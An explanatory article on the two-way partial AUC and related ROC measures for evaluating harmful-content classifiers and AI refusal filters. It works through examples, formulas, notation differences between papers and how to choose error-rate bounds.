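# Two-way partial AUC and related measures for harmful-content classifiers and refusal filters

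## Scores, thresholds and the two kinds of error

A harmful-content classifier is a program that estimates how likely a post, prompt or response is to break a policy. Social networks use these classifiers to remove posts. AI companies use them as refusal filters, meaning any component that decides whether an AI system declines a request. A refusal filter may be a guard model (a separate model that labels text as safe or unsafe), a small classifier that reads the main model's internal activations, or the main model's own trained refusals. Any of these can let harmful content through or block a legitimate request. The two-way partial AUC, which statisticians proposed for medical tests, measures a classifier's performance only over the settings where the rates of both errors stay within limits chosen in advance.

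### From a score to a decision

Most classifiers give each item a numerical score. The operator picks a threshold, and the filter blocks every item that scores above it. OpenAI's moderation service for developers works this way. For each text or image, it returns a score between 0 and 1 in each of thirteen categories, including harassment, self-harm and violence, and an overall verdict on whether the item is flagged.

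OpenAI's documentation uses a frame from a war film as its worked example, and the service gives it a violence score above 0.8. A social-media site with a threshold of 0.8 would take down a post of this frame, while a site with a threshold higher than the frame's score would leave it up. Whether either decision is a mistake depends on the site's policy, not on the score. Removing the frame is an error if the policy exempts fiction, and leaving it up is an error if the policy bars all images of violent death. OpenAI tells developers to treat scores as signals for their own policy, not as automatic blocking decisions.

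Suppose a nurse asks a chatbot how manufacturers grow the virus in a live vaccine, and a biology classifier gives the question a score of 0.6. A threshold of 0.5 would block the question, while a threshold of 0.7 would let it pass. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that when a biology classifier fires on a request to Fable 5, the system sends the request to Opus 5, a model with less biological capability, instead of refusing it outright. Live vaccines are one of Anthropic's examples of why harmful and legitimate requests are hard to separate, since manufacturers have to grow the pathogen that the vaccine protects against.

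Statisticians call the items that a test looks for "positives", so here the harmful items are the positives. A false positive is a benign item that the filter blocks, and a false negative, or miss, is a harmful item that it passes.

The two errors harm different people. A miss hurts third parties, such as the target of a threat, the viewers of a violent clip or the many potential victims of a biological weapon. A false positive hurts the person who made the request or wrote the post. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because it judged that misuse could be catastrophic, and it knew that this would hurt legitimate biology users. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* uses the term "safety margin" for the probably benign requests that its classifiers are designed to block, and says that users experience it as a model refusing reasonable requests, which researchers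 call over-refusal. On social networks, false positives affect people who post, and Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) mentions their frustration and lost trust.

### Rates, and what they are rates of

Each of the standard rates divides one count by another, and most confusion about filters comes from forgetting which count is the denominator. For example, a service might receive 10 million requests a day, of which 0.1% are harmful, and use a filter with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.5%.

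| Quantity | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | harmful items ÷ all items | 10,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 0.1% |
| True positive rate (TPR) | harmful items blocked ÷ all harmful items | 9,000 ÷ 10,000 = 90% |
| Miss rate (1 − TPR) | harmful items passed ÷ all harmful items | 1,000 ÷ 10,000 = 10% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | benign items blocked ÷ all benign items | 49,950 ÷ 9,990,000 = 0.5% |
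| Precision | harmful items blocked ÷ all items blocked | 9,000 ÷ 58,950 ≈ 15% |

The filter catches 9,000 harmful requests and misses 1,000. It also blocks 49,950 benign ones, so about 85 of every 100 blocks hit a legitimate user. An FPR of 0.5% sounds small, but benign requests outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1, and half a percent of a very large group is still far bigger than 90% of a very small one. With π for prevalence, the relation is

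precision = (TPR × π) ÷ (TPR × π + FPR × (1 − π)).

If 1% of requests were harmful, the same filter would have a precision of about 65%. If 0.01% were harmful, its precision would fall below 2%. To reach 50% precision at the original prevalence with the same TPR, the operator would need to lower the FPR to about 0.09%.

Meta's figures for Facebook and Instagram show the same pattern. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) states that the company removed less than 1% of all content that quarter and wrongly removed less than 0.1% of it. Yet about one removal in ten was a mistake, since precision was above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives average precision of around 91% and 92% for the first half of 2026. The 0.1% figure is close to an FPR because nearly everything people post is benign, and it looks reassuring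 for the same reason that 0.5% did above.

Precision doesn't account for the harmful items that a filter misses. Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes how reviewers estimate it by labeling a sample of the items that the company acted on and counting how many truly broke the rules. A filter that blocks only the most blatant 1% of harm can therefore have very high precision. An overall precision figure can also hide large differences between types of harm. Meta acts on hundreds of millions of pieces of spam on Facebook in a quarter and on fewer than 10 million pieces of violence and incitement, so it measures precision for each harm separately before it adds up the wrongful removals. The number of wrongful removals can rise while precision holds steady, because the company removes more. Similarly, a fixed FPR produces more false blocks when there is more harmless traffic, as *The Entanglement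 Wall* (2026), a study of classifiers that read a model's activations, points out.

The 0.5% in the example is low compared with published guard models. *PGuard* (2026) reports that the variants in its family of guard models block on average between 3.69% and 5.05% of benign text queries. At 10 million requests a day, that would be roughly 370,000 to 500,000 wrongful blocks.

An FPR also depends on the set of benign items as much as on the filter. On XSTest and OR-Bench, two benchmarks that test for over-refusal, one PGuard variant blocks 6.12% of queries on average and the others block between 13.63% and 15.35%. *The Entanglement Wall* reports that low false blocking on one benchmark did not carry over to legitimate requests on the same topics as harmful ones. The study's reference classifiers still blocked between 9 and 18 of 70 such requests.

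It is hard to compare two filters using a single pair of rates for each. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports an FPR of 26.8% and a miss rate of 15.6% for its guard model over a large suite of benchmarks. Of the thirty-five guards in its comparison, twenty-five have a lower FPR, but only eight have a lower miss rate. The model may separate harmful from benign items less well than those twenty-five, or it may separate them just as well but use a lower threshold, which catches more harmful items and blocks more benign ones. Distinguishing these explanations requires looking at all the thresholds, not just one operating point, which is the pair of TPR and FPR that one threshold produces.

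### The ROC curve

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots TPR against FPR for every possible threshold. The name comes from military radar, for which engineers developed the method from 1941 onwards. The table shows how to build a curve from nine invented items, four harmful and five benign, listed from the highest score to the lowest. In each row, the last two columns give TPR and FPR when the threshold is just below that item's score, so that the filter blocks that item and everything above it.

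| Score | Item | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | harmful | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.90 | harmful | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.80 | benign | 0.50 | 0.2 |
| 0.70 | harmful | 0.75 | 0.2 |
| 0.55 | benign | 0.75 | 0.4 |
| 0.40 | benign | 0.75 | 0.6 |
| 0.30 | harmful | 1.00 | 0.6 |
| 0.20 | benign | 1.00 | 0.8 |
| 0.05 | benign | 1.00 | 1.0 |

With the threshold above 0.95, the filter blocks nothing, so the curve starts at the bottom left corner of the square, where both rates are zero. As the threshold falls, the curve moves up by a quarter for each of the four harmful items it passes and right by a fifth for each of the five benign items. The curve ends at the top right corner, where the filter blocks everything. A perfect classifier would score every harmful item above every benign one, so its curve would go straight up to the top left corner and then right. A classifier that assigns scores at random produces,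 on average, the diagonal.

Changing the threshold moves the operating point along this curve, which can reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other. Reducing both requires different scores, which usually means a different classifier. Anthropic changed the classifier itself when it updated its biology safeguards in August 2026. The company rewrote the rules that define what the classifier should catch, specified exemptions for benign uses in detail, and retrained it on new data. In its tests, biology requests went to the weaker model about 85% less often, while the new classifier still generally flagged harmful and dual-use research content. But "generally" doesn't give a TPR, and without one for each version, nobody can put the two on the same plot and tell how much of the 85% came from better separation and how much from a more lenient boundary.

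### The area under the curve

The area under the ROC curve (AUC) summarizes the whole curve in one number. In the nine-item example, each benign item adds a vertical strip 0.2 wide. The strips are 0.50, 0.75, 0.75, 1.00 and 1.00 high, so the area is 0.2 × 4.00 = 0.80.

The same number has a second meaning, which is often the easier one to think with. The height of the strip for a given benign item is the share of harmful items that score above that item. Adding up the strips therefore counts the pairs, one harmful item and one benign, in which the harmful item has the higher score. The example has 4 × 5 = 20 pairs. The benign item at 0.80 scores below two harmful items, those at 0.55 and 0.40 score below three each, and the last two score below all four, which makes 16 correctly ordered pairs out of 20, or 0.80 again. For a whole population of items, Yang and Ying (2022), in *AUC Maximization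 in the Era of Big Data and AI*, a survey of methods for training classifiers to raise this number, write the identity as

AUC = ∫₀¹ ROC(u) du = Pr( f(x₊) > f(x₋) ).

Here u is the FPR, ROC(u) is the TPR at that FPR, f is the classifier's score, x₊ is a randomly drawn harmful item, and x₋ is a randomly drawn benign item. An AUC of 0.5 means chance-level ranking, and an AUC of 1 means perfect ranking.

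The AUC does not depend on prevalence, because TPR is calculated only from harmful items and FPR only from benign ones. At a threshold of 0.6, the filter in the nine-item example blocks three harmful items and one benign one, a precision of 75%. If every benign item is replaced with a thousand copies of itself, the curve and the AUC stay the same, but the filter blocks three harmful items and a thousand benign ones, and precision drops to 0.3%. The AUC is therefore convenient for comparing classifiers on test sets with a much higher share of harmful items than real traffic, but you cannot tell from a high AUC what share of blocks will be correct.

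The AUC also does not change when the scores are rescaled in a way that keeps their order. Squaring all nine scores, for example, keeps every pair in the same order, so the curve does not move. But a filter with its threshold still at 0.6 now passes the harmful item that used to score 0.70, because that item's new score is 0.49. TPR falls from 0.75 to 0.50, although the classifier ranks items as well as before. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind its moderation service, and warns developers that policies that rely on particular scores may need recalibration when it does.

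A more serious weakness for grading filters is that the AUC gives equal weight to every part of the FPR axis. A filter that ranks 90% of harmful items above every benign item and the other 10% below every benign item has an AUC of 0.90. So does a filter that ranks all harmful items below the top tenth of benign items and above the rest. On the service with 10 million requests a day, the first filter can catch 9,000 of the 10,000 harmful requests without blocking any legitimate users. The second has to block 999,000 benign requests before it catches any harmful ones.

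Most points in the ROC square represent filters that nobody would deploy. Those in the right half represent filters that block more than half of all legitimate requests, yet that half can contribute up to 0.5 of the AUC. If an operator can accept an FPR of at most 1% and needs a TPR of at least 80%, the acceptable settings fill a rectangle 0.01 wide and 0.2 high in the top left corner, which is 0.2% of the square. Yang, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *Two-Way Partial AUC and Its Properties*, made a similar argument about medical diagnosis. A test with a high FPR leads to healthy people receiving scarce treatment, and a test with a low TPR leaves people with a lethal disease undiagnosed, so they proposed measuring only the area outside both regions.

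## How the two-way partial AUC is defined and computed

### From one limit to two

Statisticians measured parts of the ROC curve for a quarter of a century before Yang and colleagues put limits on both error rates. McClish (1989), in *Analyzing a Portion of the ROC Curve*, showed how to calculate the area over a chosen range of FPR, which researchers now call the one-way partial AUC. If the range runs from zero to an FPR cap c, the area is

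one-way partial AUC = ∫₀ᶜ ROC(u) du.

This area is also the probability that a random harmful item outscores a random benign one and that the benign one is among the highest-scoring share c of benign items. With a cap of c = 0.2, for example, the area includes pairs with any harmful item but only the highest-scoring fifth of benign items.

McClish applied the method to CT scans of the head that a reader assessed with and without the patient's clinical history. *A new concordant partial AUC and partial c statistic for imbalanced data* (Carrington, Fieguth and colleagues, 2020) reports that the two curves differed significantly at an FPR of exactly 10%, but not over the range from 0 to 10%. In 1996, Jiang, Metz and Nishikawa restricted the TPR instead. They compared a computer program with radiologists at reading mammograms and kept only the part of the plot with a TPR of at least 0.9, because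 they considered a missed cancer worse than an unnecessary biopsy. The program did significantly better on this partial area (p = 0.03) but not on the full AUC (p = 0.21).

Many users of medical tests need both a minimum TPR and a maximum FPR. *A novel estimator for the two-way partial AUC* (Chaibub Neto, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) cites two sets of requirements from the World Health Organization. Community screening for tuberculosis needs a TPR above 90% and an FPR below 30%, and rapid antigen tests for COVID-19 need a TPR above 80% and an FPR below 3%.

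The usual workaround was to find the FPR at which a curve reaches the TPR floor and measure the one-way area from there to the cap. Yang and colleagues objected that this area extends down to the horizontal axis, so it includes a rectangle below the floor that is unrelated to acceptable settings. Their two-way partial AUC excludes that rectangle. *When All We Need is a Piece of the Pie* (2021) introduced the measure to machine learning and presented a way to train neural networks to increase it.

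### The area and the pairs

With m for the TPR floor (the minimum) and c for the FPR cap, the measure is

two-way partial AUC = ∫₀ᶜ max( ROC(u) − m, 0 ) du.

At each FPR up to the cap, you take the height of the curve above the floor, or zero if the curve is below the floor, and add up the results. Yang and colleagues write the same area as a subtraction,

∫ ROC(u) du from u₀ to c, minus (c − u₀) × m,

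where u₀ is the FPR at which the curve reaches the floor. The first term is the old workaround and the second is the rectangle below the floor.

The subtraction is only correct if the curve reaches the floor before the cap. A classifier that assigns random scores follows the diagonal, so with a floor of 0.6 and a cap of 0.2, it reaches the floor at an FPR of 0.6, which is above the cap. Its two-way area is therefore zero, but the subtraction with u₀ = 0.6 gives 0.08, the same as for a perfect classifier. Code for the measure should check for this case before subtracting.

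The measure can also be written as a probability over pairs, as the AUC can:

Pr( f(x₊) > f(x₋), f(x₊) ≤ s₁, f(x₋) ≥ s₂ ).

Here x₊ is a random harmful item, x₋ is a random benign item and f is the classifier's score. TPR equals the floor m at threshold s₁, and FPR equals the cap c at threshold s₂. The harmful item must therefore come from the lowest-scoring share 1 − m of harmful items, and the benign item from the highest-scoring share c of benign items. To estimate the two-way partial AUC from a test set, you select those two groups, count the pairs in which the harmful item has the higher score, and divide by the number of all harmful-benign pairs in the test set, including those outside the two groups.

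The two-way partial AUC ignores the highest-scoring harmful items and the lowest-scoring benign ones because the filter treats them the same way at every acceptable threshold. Suppose a test set has five harmful items and ten benign ones, with a floor of 0.6 and a cap of 0.2. At any acceptable threshold, the filter blocks at least the three highest-scoring harmful items and passes at least the eight lowest-scoring benign ones. Only the other four items, two harmful and two benign, can be blocked at one acceptable threshold and passed at another, so the measure depends on how well the classifier separates those four. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2022) call them hard positives and hard negatives in *Optimizing Two-way Partial AUC with an End-to-end Framework*. For a biology filter, a hard positive might be a dangerous request worded like a bland homework question, and a hard negative might be the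 nurse's question about live vaccines.

Carrington and colleagues describe a grid that shows how areas correspond to pairs. Each row is a harmful item, with the highest score at the bottom, and each column is a benign item, with the highest score on the left. If you shade every cell in which the harmful item outscores the benign one, the border of the shaded region is the ROC curve. The cells above the TPR floor and to the left of the FPR cap form a block in the top left corner, whose rows and columns are the hard items.

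Which items are hard depends on the classifier. One filter may give its lowest scores to coded threats and another to harmful requests in a rare language, so the measure evaluates each filter on the items it handles worst rather than on a fixed set of difficult prompts. This also makes training harder, because the selected items change as the model's scores change.

Carrington and colleagues think that if you cut a ROC curve into several stretches, the partial values should add up to the full AUC. They considered counting only pairs in which both items belong to the same stretch, but rejected this because it leaves out pairs with items from different stretches. Their own measure, which averages the area below a stretch of curve with the area to its right, does add up. The two-way area doesn't, for much the same reason as the count they rejected. This is a drawback for someone who wants to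 explain where a classifier's AUC comes from, but it hardly matters to someone with a fixed floor and cap, since no acceptable threshold could affect the omitted pairs.

### The maximum value

A perfect classifier fills the whole region, which is 1 − m high and c wide, so the largest possible value is (1 − m) × c. That maximum is 0.03 for the tuberculosis requirements and 0.006 for the antigen tests. A raw value of 0.005 would be poor for the first and excellent for the second.

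Dividing by the maximum solves this:

normalized two-way partial AUC = two-way partial AUC ÷ ( (1 − m) × c ).

The result ranges from 0 to 1 and is the share of hard pairs that the classifier orders correctly. It is not comparable with a full AUC, where random scores give 0.5. Here, random scores give 0 if the floor on the true positive rate is at least as high as the cap on the false positive rate, because the ROC diagonal then never enters the region.

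Software for one-way areas often uses another scale. The documentation of MedCalc, a statistics program, attributes this formula to McClish:

½ × ( 1 + (area − minimum) ÷ (maximum − minimum) ).

McClish's formula takes the area under the diagonal as the minimum and rescales the partial area so that, like an ordinary AUC, it is 0.5 for chance and 1 for a perfect classifier. A value of 0.6 would therefore be weak on McClish's scale, but on the normalized two-way scale it means that the classifier ranks most of its hardest pairs correctly.

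### A worked example

Two classifiers, A and B, score the same five harmful and ten benign items. Both give the benign items 0.85, 0.50, and eight scores of 0.30 or below. They differ on the harmful items:

| Classifier | Scores of the five harmful items |
|---|---|
| A | 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.60, 0.40 |
| B | 0.95, 0.90, 0.88, 0.40, 0.35 |

There are 5 × 10 = 50 pairs, and each classifier ranks four of them wrongly. In A, the benign item at 0.85 outscores three harmful items, and the benign item at 0.50 outscores one harmful item. In B, each of these benign items outscores two harmful items. Both classifiers therefore have an AUC of 46 ÷ 50 = 0.92.

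The one-way area up to an FPR of 0.2 is also the same for A and B, at 0.12. It covers the two highest-scoring benign items, each adding a strip 0.1 wide. The strips are 0.4 and 0.8 high for A, and both are 0.6 high for B.

Adding a TPR floor of 0.6 does not change the hard benign items, which are still those scored 0.85 and 0.50. The hard harmful items are now the lowest-scoring 40% of the harmful items, which is two for each classifier.

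| Hard harmful item | Against benign 0.85 | Against benign 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| A, 0.60 | wrong | correct |
| A, 0.40 | wrong | wrong |
| B, 0.40 | wrong | wrong |
| B, 0.35 | wrong | wrong |

A gets one pair of four right. Its raw value is 1 ÷ 50 = 0.02 and the maximum is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, so the normalized value is 0.02 ÷ 0.08 = 0.25. B gets no pairs right and scores zero.

Drawing the curve for A gives the same answer. A blocks two harmful items before any benign ones, so the curve starts with a strip 0.4 high, which is below the floor and adds nothing. After the first benign item, the curve rises to 0.8, which is 0.2 above the floor. This strip is 0.1 wide, so its area is 0.02. The curve for B stays exactly at the floor of 0.6 across both strips, so its area is zero.

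Chaibub Neto and colleagues found a way to get the value from standard software. It needs the full AUC, the one-way area within the FPR cap, and the matching area above the TPR floor:

two-way area = area within the cap + area above the floor − ( AUC − m × (1 − c) ).

For A, this is 0.12 + 0.34 − (0.92 − 0.48) = 0.02. For B, the area above the floor is 0.32 instead of 0.34, so the result is zero. Like the subtraction, this formula gives a wrong value when the curve misses the region, so the researchers first check whether the curve enters it.

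The formula was developed as a faster alternative to the original program, an R package called tpAUC, which compares harmful and benign items pair by pair. On a laptop-class processor, tpAUC took more than 25 minutes on a simulated test set of 100,000 cases. At 20,000 cases, tpAUC could take over a minute, while the formula took a fraction of a second. The difference matters most for confidence intervals, which usually require recalculating the measure many times.

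The example does not show that A is the better classifier in general. The next table gives the largest number of harmful items each classifier can block for a given number of wrongly blocked benign items.

| Benign items blocked | FPR | Harmful items blocked by A | Harmful items blocked by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

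If the operator must not block any benign items, B is better because it catches three harmful items and A catches two. A is better only if the operator can accept one wrongful block. The two-way area includes A's lead in the second row but not B's lead in the first, because B's extra catch only brings it up to the floor.

Different bounds can reverse the result. With a floor of 0.4 and a cap of 0.1, A scores zero and B scores 0.02 out of a possible 0.06. In *Considerations on the region of interest in the ROC space*, Lavazza and Morasca (2021) warn that different borders can produce opposite evaluations of the same tests. An operator should therefore choose the bounds before seeing the classifiers' scores, and for reasons unrelated to the classifiers.

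### Symbols that change meaning

Notation for the two bounds varies between papers, and some papers use one symbol in two ways. For example, in *Stochastic Primal-Dual Double Block-Coordinate for Two-way Partial AUC Maximization*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) use a symbol for the share of harmful items that a filter may miss, instead of the share it must catch. The table gives the example's bounds in each source's notation.

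| Source | TPR floor of 0.6 | FPR cap of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | q₀ = 0.6 | p₀ = 0.2 |
| Chaibub Neto and colleagues | b_se = 0.6 | b_sp = 0.8 |
| *When All We Need is a Piece of the Pie* | α = 0.6 | β = 0.2 |
| Yang, Xu and colleagues | α = 0.6 in the abstract, 0.4 in the definition | β = 0.2 |
| Yang and Ying | α = 0.6 in the definition, 0.4 in the pair count | β = 0.2 |
| Zhou and colleagues | θ₀ = 0.4 | θ₁ = 0.2 |

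Yang and colleagues also swap p₀ and q₀ in the sentence that introduces their integral, although the integral itself follows the table.

These slips can change a result. Yang and Ying define α as the TPR floor, but their formula for a test set selects the lowest-scoring share α of harmful items, when it should select 1 − α. With a floor of 0.6, the formula selects three harmful items instead of two, and A and B both score 0.04 even though their correct scores differ. A quick check is to raise the TPR floor and confirm that the formula selects fewer harmful items.

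The scale can vary too. Yang, Xu and colleagues at one point write the measure as 1 minus the fraction of all pairs that are hard and wrongly ordered. By that formula, A gets 0.94 and B gets 0.92, the lowest score possible with these bounds. A's performance can therefore be reported as 0.02, 0.25 or 0.94.

Papers also differ in how they treat ties. Yang and colleagues' pair count treats a harmful and a benign item with equal scores as correctly ordered. Chaibub Neto and colleagues' version requires the harmful item to score strictly higher, and Carrington and colleagues give ties half credit when computing the full AUC. The choice hardly matters when scores are finely graded, but a guard model that produces only a few distinct scores will have many ties.

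### How the one-way area can mislead

Yang and colleagues use two scenarios to argue for their measure. In both, the one-way area is the old workaround, which starts at the FPR where each curve reaches the TPR floor rather than at an FPR of zero.

In the first scenario, one test is better than the other at every FPR, and both measures rank the two correctly. But the one-way area includes differences below the TPR floor, which are irrelevant. In the researchers' simulation, with a TPR floor and an FPR cap of 0.5, the weaker test had about 39% of the stronger one's two-way area but 58% of its one-way area. The one-way measure therefore made the tests look more alike than they were within the acceptable region.

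Yang and colleagues also claim that this dilution makes a difference harder to detect statistically, but their evidence for this is weaker. With 30 diseased and 30 healthy subjects, the difference was detected in 92.0% of simulated studies using the two-way area, 91.6% using the one-way area, and only 33% using the full AUC. At larger sample sizes, the gap between the two-way and one-way areas was never much above one percentage point. The simulation is therefore a better argument against the full AUC than against the one-way area.

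In the second scenario the curves cross, and the one-way area ranks the wrong test higher. One curve reaches the floor early and then rises slowly, while the other reaches it later but climbs higher before the cap. The early curve has a wider rectangle below the floor, and the extra area can outweigh the other curve's lead above the floor.

A and B are a small example of this. B reaches a TPR of 0.6 at an FPR of zero, so its one-way area from that point is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. A reaches that TPR at an FPR of 0.1, and its area is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. B's area is larger entirely because of the rectangle below the TPR floor.

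Yang and colleagues found the same reversal in real data. Their version of the Wisconsin breast cancer dataset has 30 measurements for each of 469 patients, 189 with malignant tumors and 280 with benign ones. They compared two of the measurements, Concavity SE and Worst Smoothness, as tests for cancer, with a TPR floor of 0.5 and an FPR cap of 0.35.

| | Concavity SE | Worst Smoothness |
|---|---|---|
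| Full AUC | 0.7808 | 0.7541 |
| FPR where the curve reaches the floor | 0.19 | 0.152 |
| One-way area from there to the cap | 0.1101 | 0.1253 |
| Two-way area | 0.0311 | 0.0278 |

The one-way area favors Worst Smoothness and the two-way area favors Concavity SE. The rectangle below the floor explains the reversal. It is 0.5 × (0.35 − 0.152) = 0.099 for Worst Smoothness and 0.5 × (0.35 − 0.19) = 0.080 for Concavity SE. This difference of 0.019 is several times larger than the difference of 0.0033 between the two-way areas, which goes the other way. (A note under the original table names Worst Smoothness as the better marker, but the numbers and the main text both favor Concavity SE.)

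The paper states that only the two-way area selects Concavity SE, but the full AUC does too. Its lead in two-way area is also small. The largest possible two-way area with these bounds is 0.175, so the normalized values are about 0.18 and 0.16. With fewer than 500 patients, a gap this small could easily be chance. The example shows that the two measures can disagree on real data, but it is much weaker evidence that Concavity SE is the better test.

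The researchers also used regression to estimate how patients' other measurements relate to accuracy within the region. The coefficient for compactness SE in patients with malignant tumors was negative for the two-way area and positive for the one-way area under all four pairs of bounds they tried. With both bounds at 0.5, for example, it was −32.89 for the two-way area and 13.24 for the one-way area. They report no standard errors for these coefficients, so it is hard to judge how reliable the change of sign is.

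Yang, Xu and colleagues say the one-way area is wrong in such cases, because the curve with the larger two-way area has a higher average TPR within the region, while the other curve has the larger one-way area because of the wide rectangle beneath the region. That is convincing if the operator might use any setting in the region. But reaching the floor early is also useful, since the filter then meets the minimum TPR with fewer wrongful blocks. This increases the two-way area only if the curve then rises above the floor. An operator who needs to catch 60% of harm and wants to block as few legitimate users as possible would choose B, and for that purpose the FPR at the floor is a better guide than either area.

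### What a zero can mean

The two-way area is zero when TPR at the FPR cap is below the TPR floor, because the curve then passes below the region. With a floor of 0.6 and a cap of 0.2, a developer could improve a filter from catching 5% of harmful items at the cap to catching 59%, and the area would still be zero. Strict bounds make a zero score more likely, and a team that compares several early versions of a filter may find that they all score zero.

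B, by contrast, scores zero because its curve follows the bottom edge of the region and then goes straight up the right edge, leaving no area under it within the region. B still meets both bounds at several thresholds, and at an FPR of exactly 0.2 it catches all five harmful items, as A does. This kind of zero happens most easily in small test sets, where the curve moves in large steps.

A positive value means that at least one hard pair is in the right order, so a threshold just below the score of that pair's harmful item beats the floor and stays under the cap on the test set. A zero doesn't prove that no acceptable threshold exists, but you can check by looking up the TPR at the cap and the FPR at the floor. B has a TPR of 1.0 at the cap and an FPR of 0 at the floor, so it clearly passes, while a filter with a TPR of 0.59 at the cap just fails.

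## Choosing the measure and its bounds

A two-way partial AUC means little without a reason for its cap on the false positive rate and its floor on the true positive rate. An operator can work out both from quantities it already has views about, such as how many legitimate users it is willing to block.

### The FPR cap

The simplest method is to decide how many benign items the filter may wrongly block, and divide by the number it will see:

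c = tolerable wrongful blocks ÷ benign items.

The service in the earlier example receives 10 million requests a day, of which 9,990,000 are benign. If the operator can accept 10,000 wrongful blocks a day, the cap on the false positive rate is about 0.1%.

The cap applies to each request, so a person's chance of being wrongly blocked grows with use. If errors were independent, someone who sends 20 requests a day would have a 2% chance of at least one wrongful block in a day at that cap, and a 45% chance over a month. In practice errors cluster among certain users, and a virologist will be blocked far more often than a poet, so it is worth checking the FPR separately for the groups most likely to be affected.

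If a flag sends the item to a human reviewer, the cap depends on how many items the reviewers can handle. They see the true positives as well, so

c = (reviews per day − harmful items flagged) ÷ benign items.

If reviewers can handle 20,000 requests and the filter flags up to 10,000 harmful ones, that leaves room for 10,000 false positives, which again gives a false positive rate of 0.1%. If an attack doubles the number of harmful requests, a filter that catches them all leaves no room for false positives.

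Anthropic's experience gives a rough idea of how many refusals a chatbot's users will tolerate. Its Constitutional Classifiers screen conversations for jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the original system refused 0.38% of production traffic and increased compute by 23%, and this limited its use. The newer system refuses 0.05%. At 10 million requests a day, those rates would mean 38,000 and 5,000 refusals. These counts include correct refusals, but when harm is rare the FPR can't be much higher than the overall refusal rate.

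The FPR cap can be looser if a flag has milder consequences. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* describes a first classifier that uses little compute and passes suspicious exchanges to a more accurate one instead of refusing them, so the first can have more false positives. If the first stage flags 5% of benign requests and the second blocks 1% of the benign requests it sees, the overall FPR is 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.05%. True positive rates multiply in the same way, so if the second stage catches 90% of the harmful requests it sees, the first must catch 89% for the system to catch 80%.

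### The TPR floor

The floor comes from the amount of harm that may pass:

m = 1 − (harmful items that may pass ÷ all harmful items).

If 2,000 of the 10,000 harmful requests a day may pass, the floor on the true positive rate is 80%. This calculation relies on a good estimate of prevalence. If there were really 20,000 harmful requests a day, a filter that just met the same floor would let 4,000 through.

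Counting items works reasonably well for spam, where each miss does a little damage. For rare and severe harms, the rate at which persistent attackers get through is a more useful measure. If attempts are independent, a filter blocks all k attempts with probability TPRᵏ. At a TPR of 80%, an attacker with five attempts has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once. Keeping that chance below 10% requires a TPR of about 98%. These figures are optimistic because real attackers learn from their failures.

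A TPR floor of 100% makes the two-way area useless, since the region then has no height. *Towards a Trustworthy Anomaly Detection for Critical Applications* (2025) covers uses where no miss is acceptable, and describes training detectors to have a low FPR at a TPR of 100%. The threshold must then be just below the score of the lowest-scoring harmful item, so a single mislabeled item can determine the result.

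### What the bounds require of a classifier

Some pairs of bounds are out of reach for any available classifier. A simple statistical model gives a sense of how demanding a pair is. Suppose the scores of benign items follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those of harmful items follow the same distribution shifted up by d. Then

AUC = Φ(d ÷ √2) and ROC(u) = Φ(d − z).

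Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x, and z is the threshold that a share u of benign items exceeds.

For an AUC of 0.95, d is 2.326. The threshold for an FPR of 1% is also 2.326, which is the average score of the harmful items, so the filter catches only half of them. For an FPR of 0.1%, the threshold rises to 3.090 and TPR falls to 22%.

| AUC | TPR at 10% FPR | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 0.1% FPR | Normalized two-way area (floor 80%, cap 1%) |
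|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 70% | 30% | 10% | 0.00 |
| 0.95 | 85% | 50% | 22% | 0.00 |
| 0.9875 | 97% | 80% | 53% | 0.00 |
| 0.99 | 98% | 83% | 58% | 0.02 |
| 0.999 | 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 0.74 |

Under this model, a filter needs an AUC of nearly 0.99 to reach the corner of a region with a floor of 80% and a cap of 1%. Between AUCs of 0.99 and 0.999, the two-way area rises from almost nothing to 0.74, so it separates good filters whose AUCs are nearly identical. It can't separate the filters in the first three rows from one another.

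A real detector's TPR can be well above or below what this model predicts. Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, tested detectors of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that a language model will read. A simple detector based on word frequencies (TF-IDF) had an AUC of 0.92 on a test set whose benign prompts imitate attacks. For that AUC, the normal model predicts a TPR of 38% at 1% FPR, but the actual TPR was 23%. On a different test set, a fine-tuned RoBERTa language model had a lower AUC of 0.87, for which the normal model predicts a TPR of 23%, but the actual TPR was 44%. The table is therefore a guide to how strict a pair of bounds is, but it can't replace measuring the curve.

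### How moving a bound reverses a ranking

In the same study, the curves for TF-IDF and DeBERTa, another fine-tuned language model, cross on the test set with imitation attacks. TF-IDF catches fewer attacks than DeBERTa at FPRs of 1% and 5%, but more at 10%. The first three rows below are averages over three training runs. The areas are calculated from those averages by joining the points with straight lines.

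| Measure | TF-IDF | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| TPR at 1% FPR | 23% | 35% |
| TPR at 5% FPR | 54% | 60% |
| TPR at 10% FPR | 75% | 64% |
| Average TPR up to 10% FPR (one-way area ÷ cap) | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Normalized two-way area, floor 50%, cap 5% | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Normalized two-way area, floor 50%, cap 10% | 0.15 | 0.14 |

With the TPR floor in place, raising the FPR cap from 5% to 10% changes the winner from DeBERTa to TF-IDF. Without the floor, DeBERTa still has the larger area up to 10%, because it does better at very low FPRs. The floor removes most of that advantage, since neither detector catches half of the attacks at those rates.

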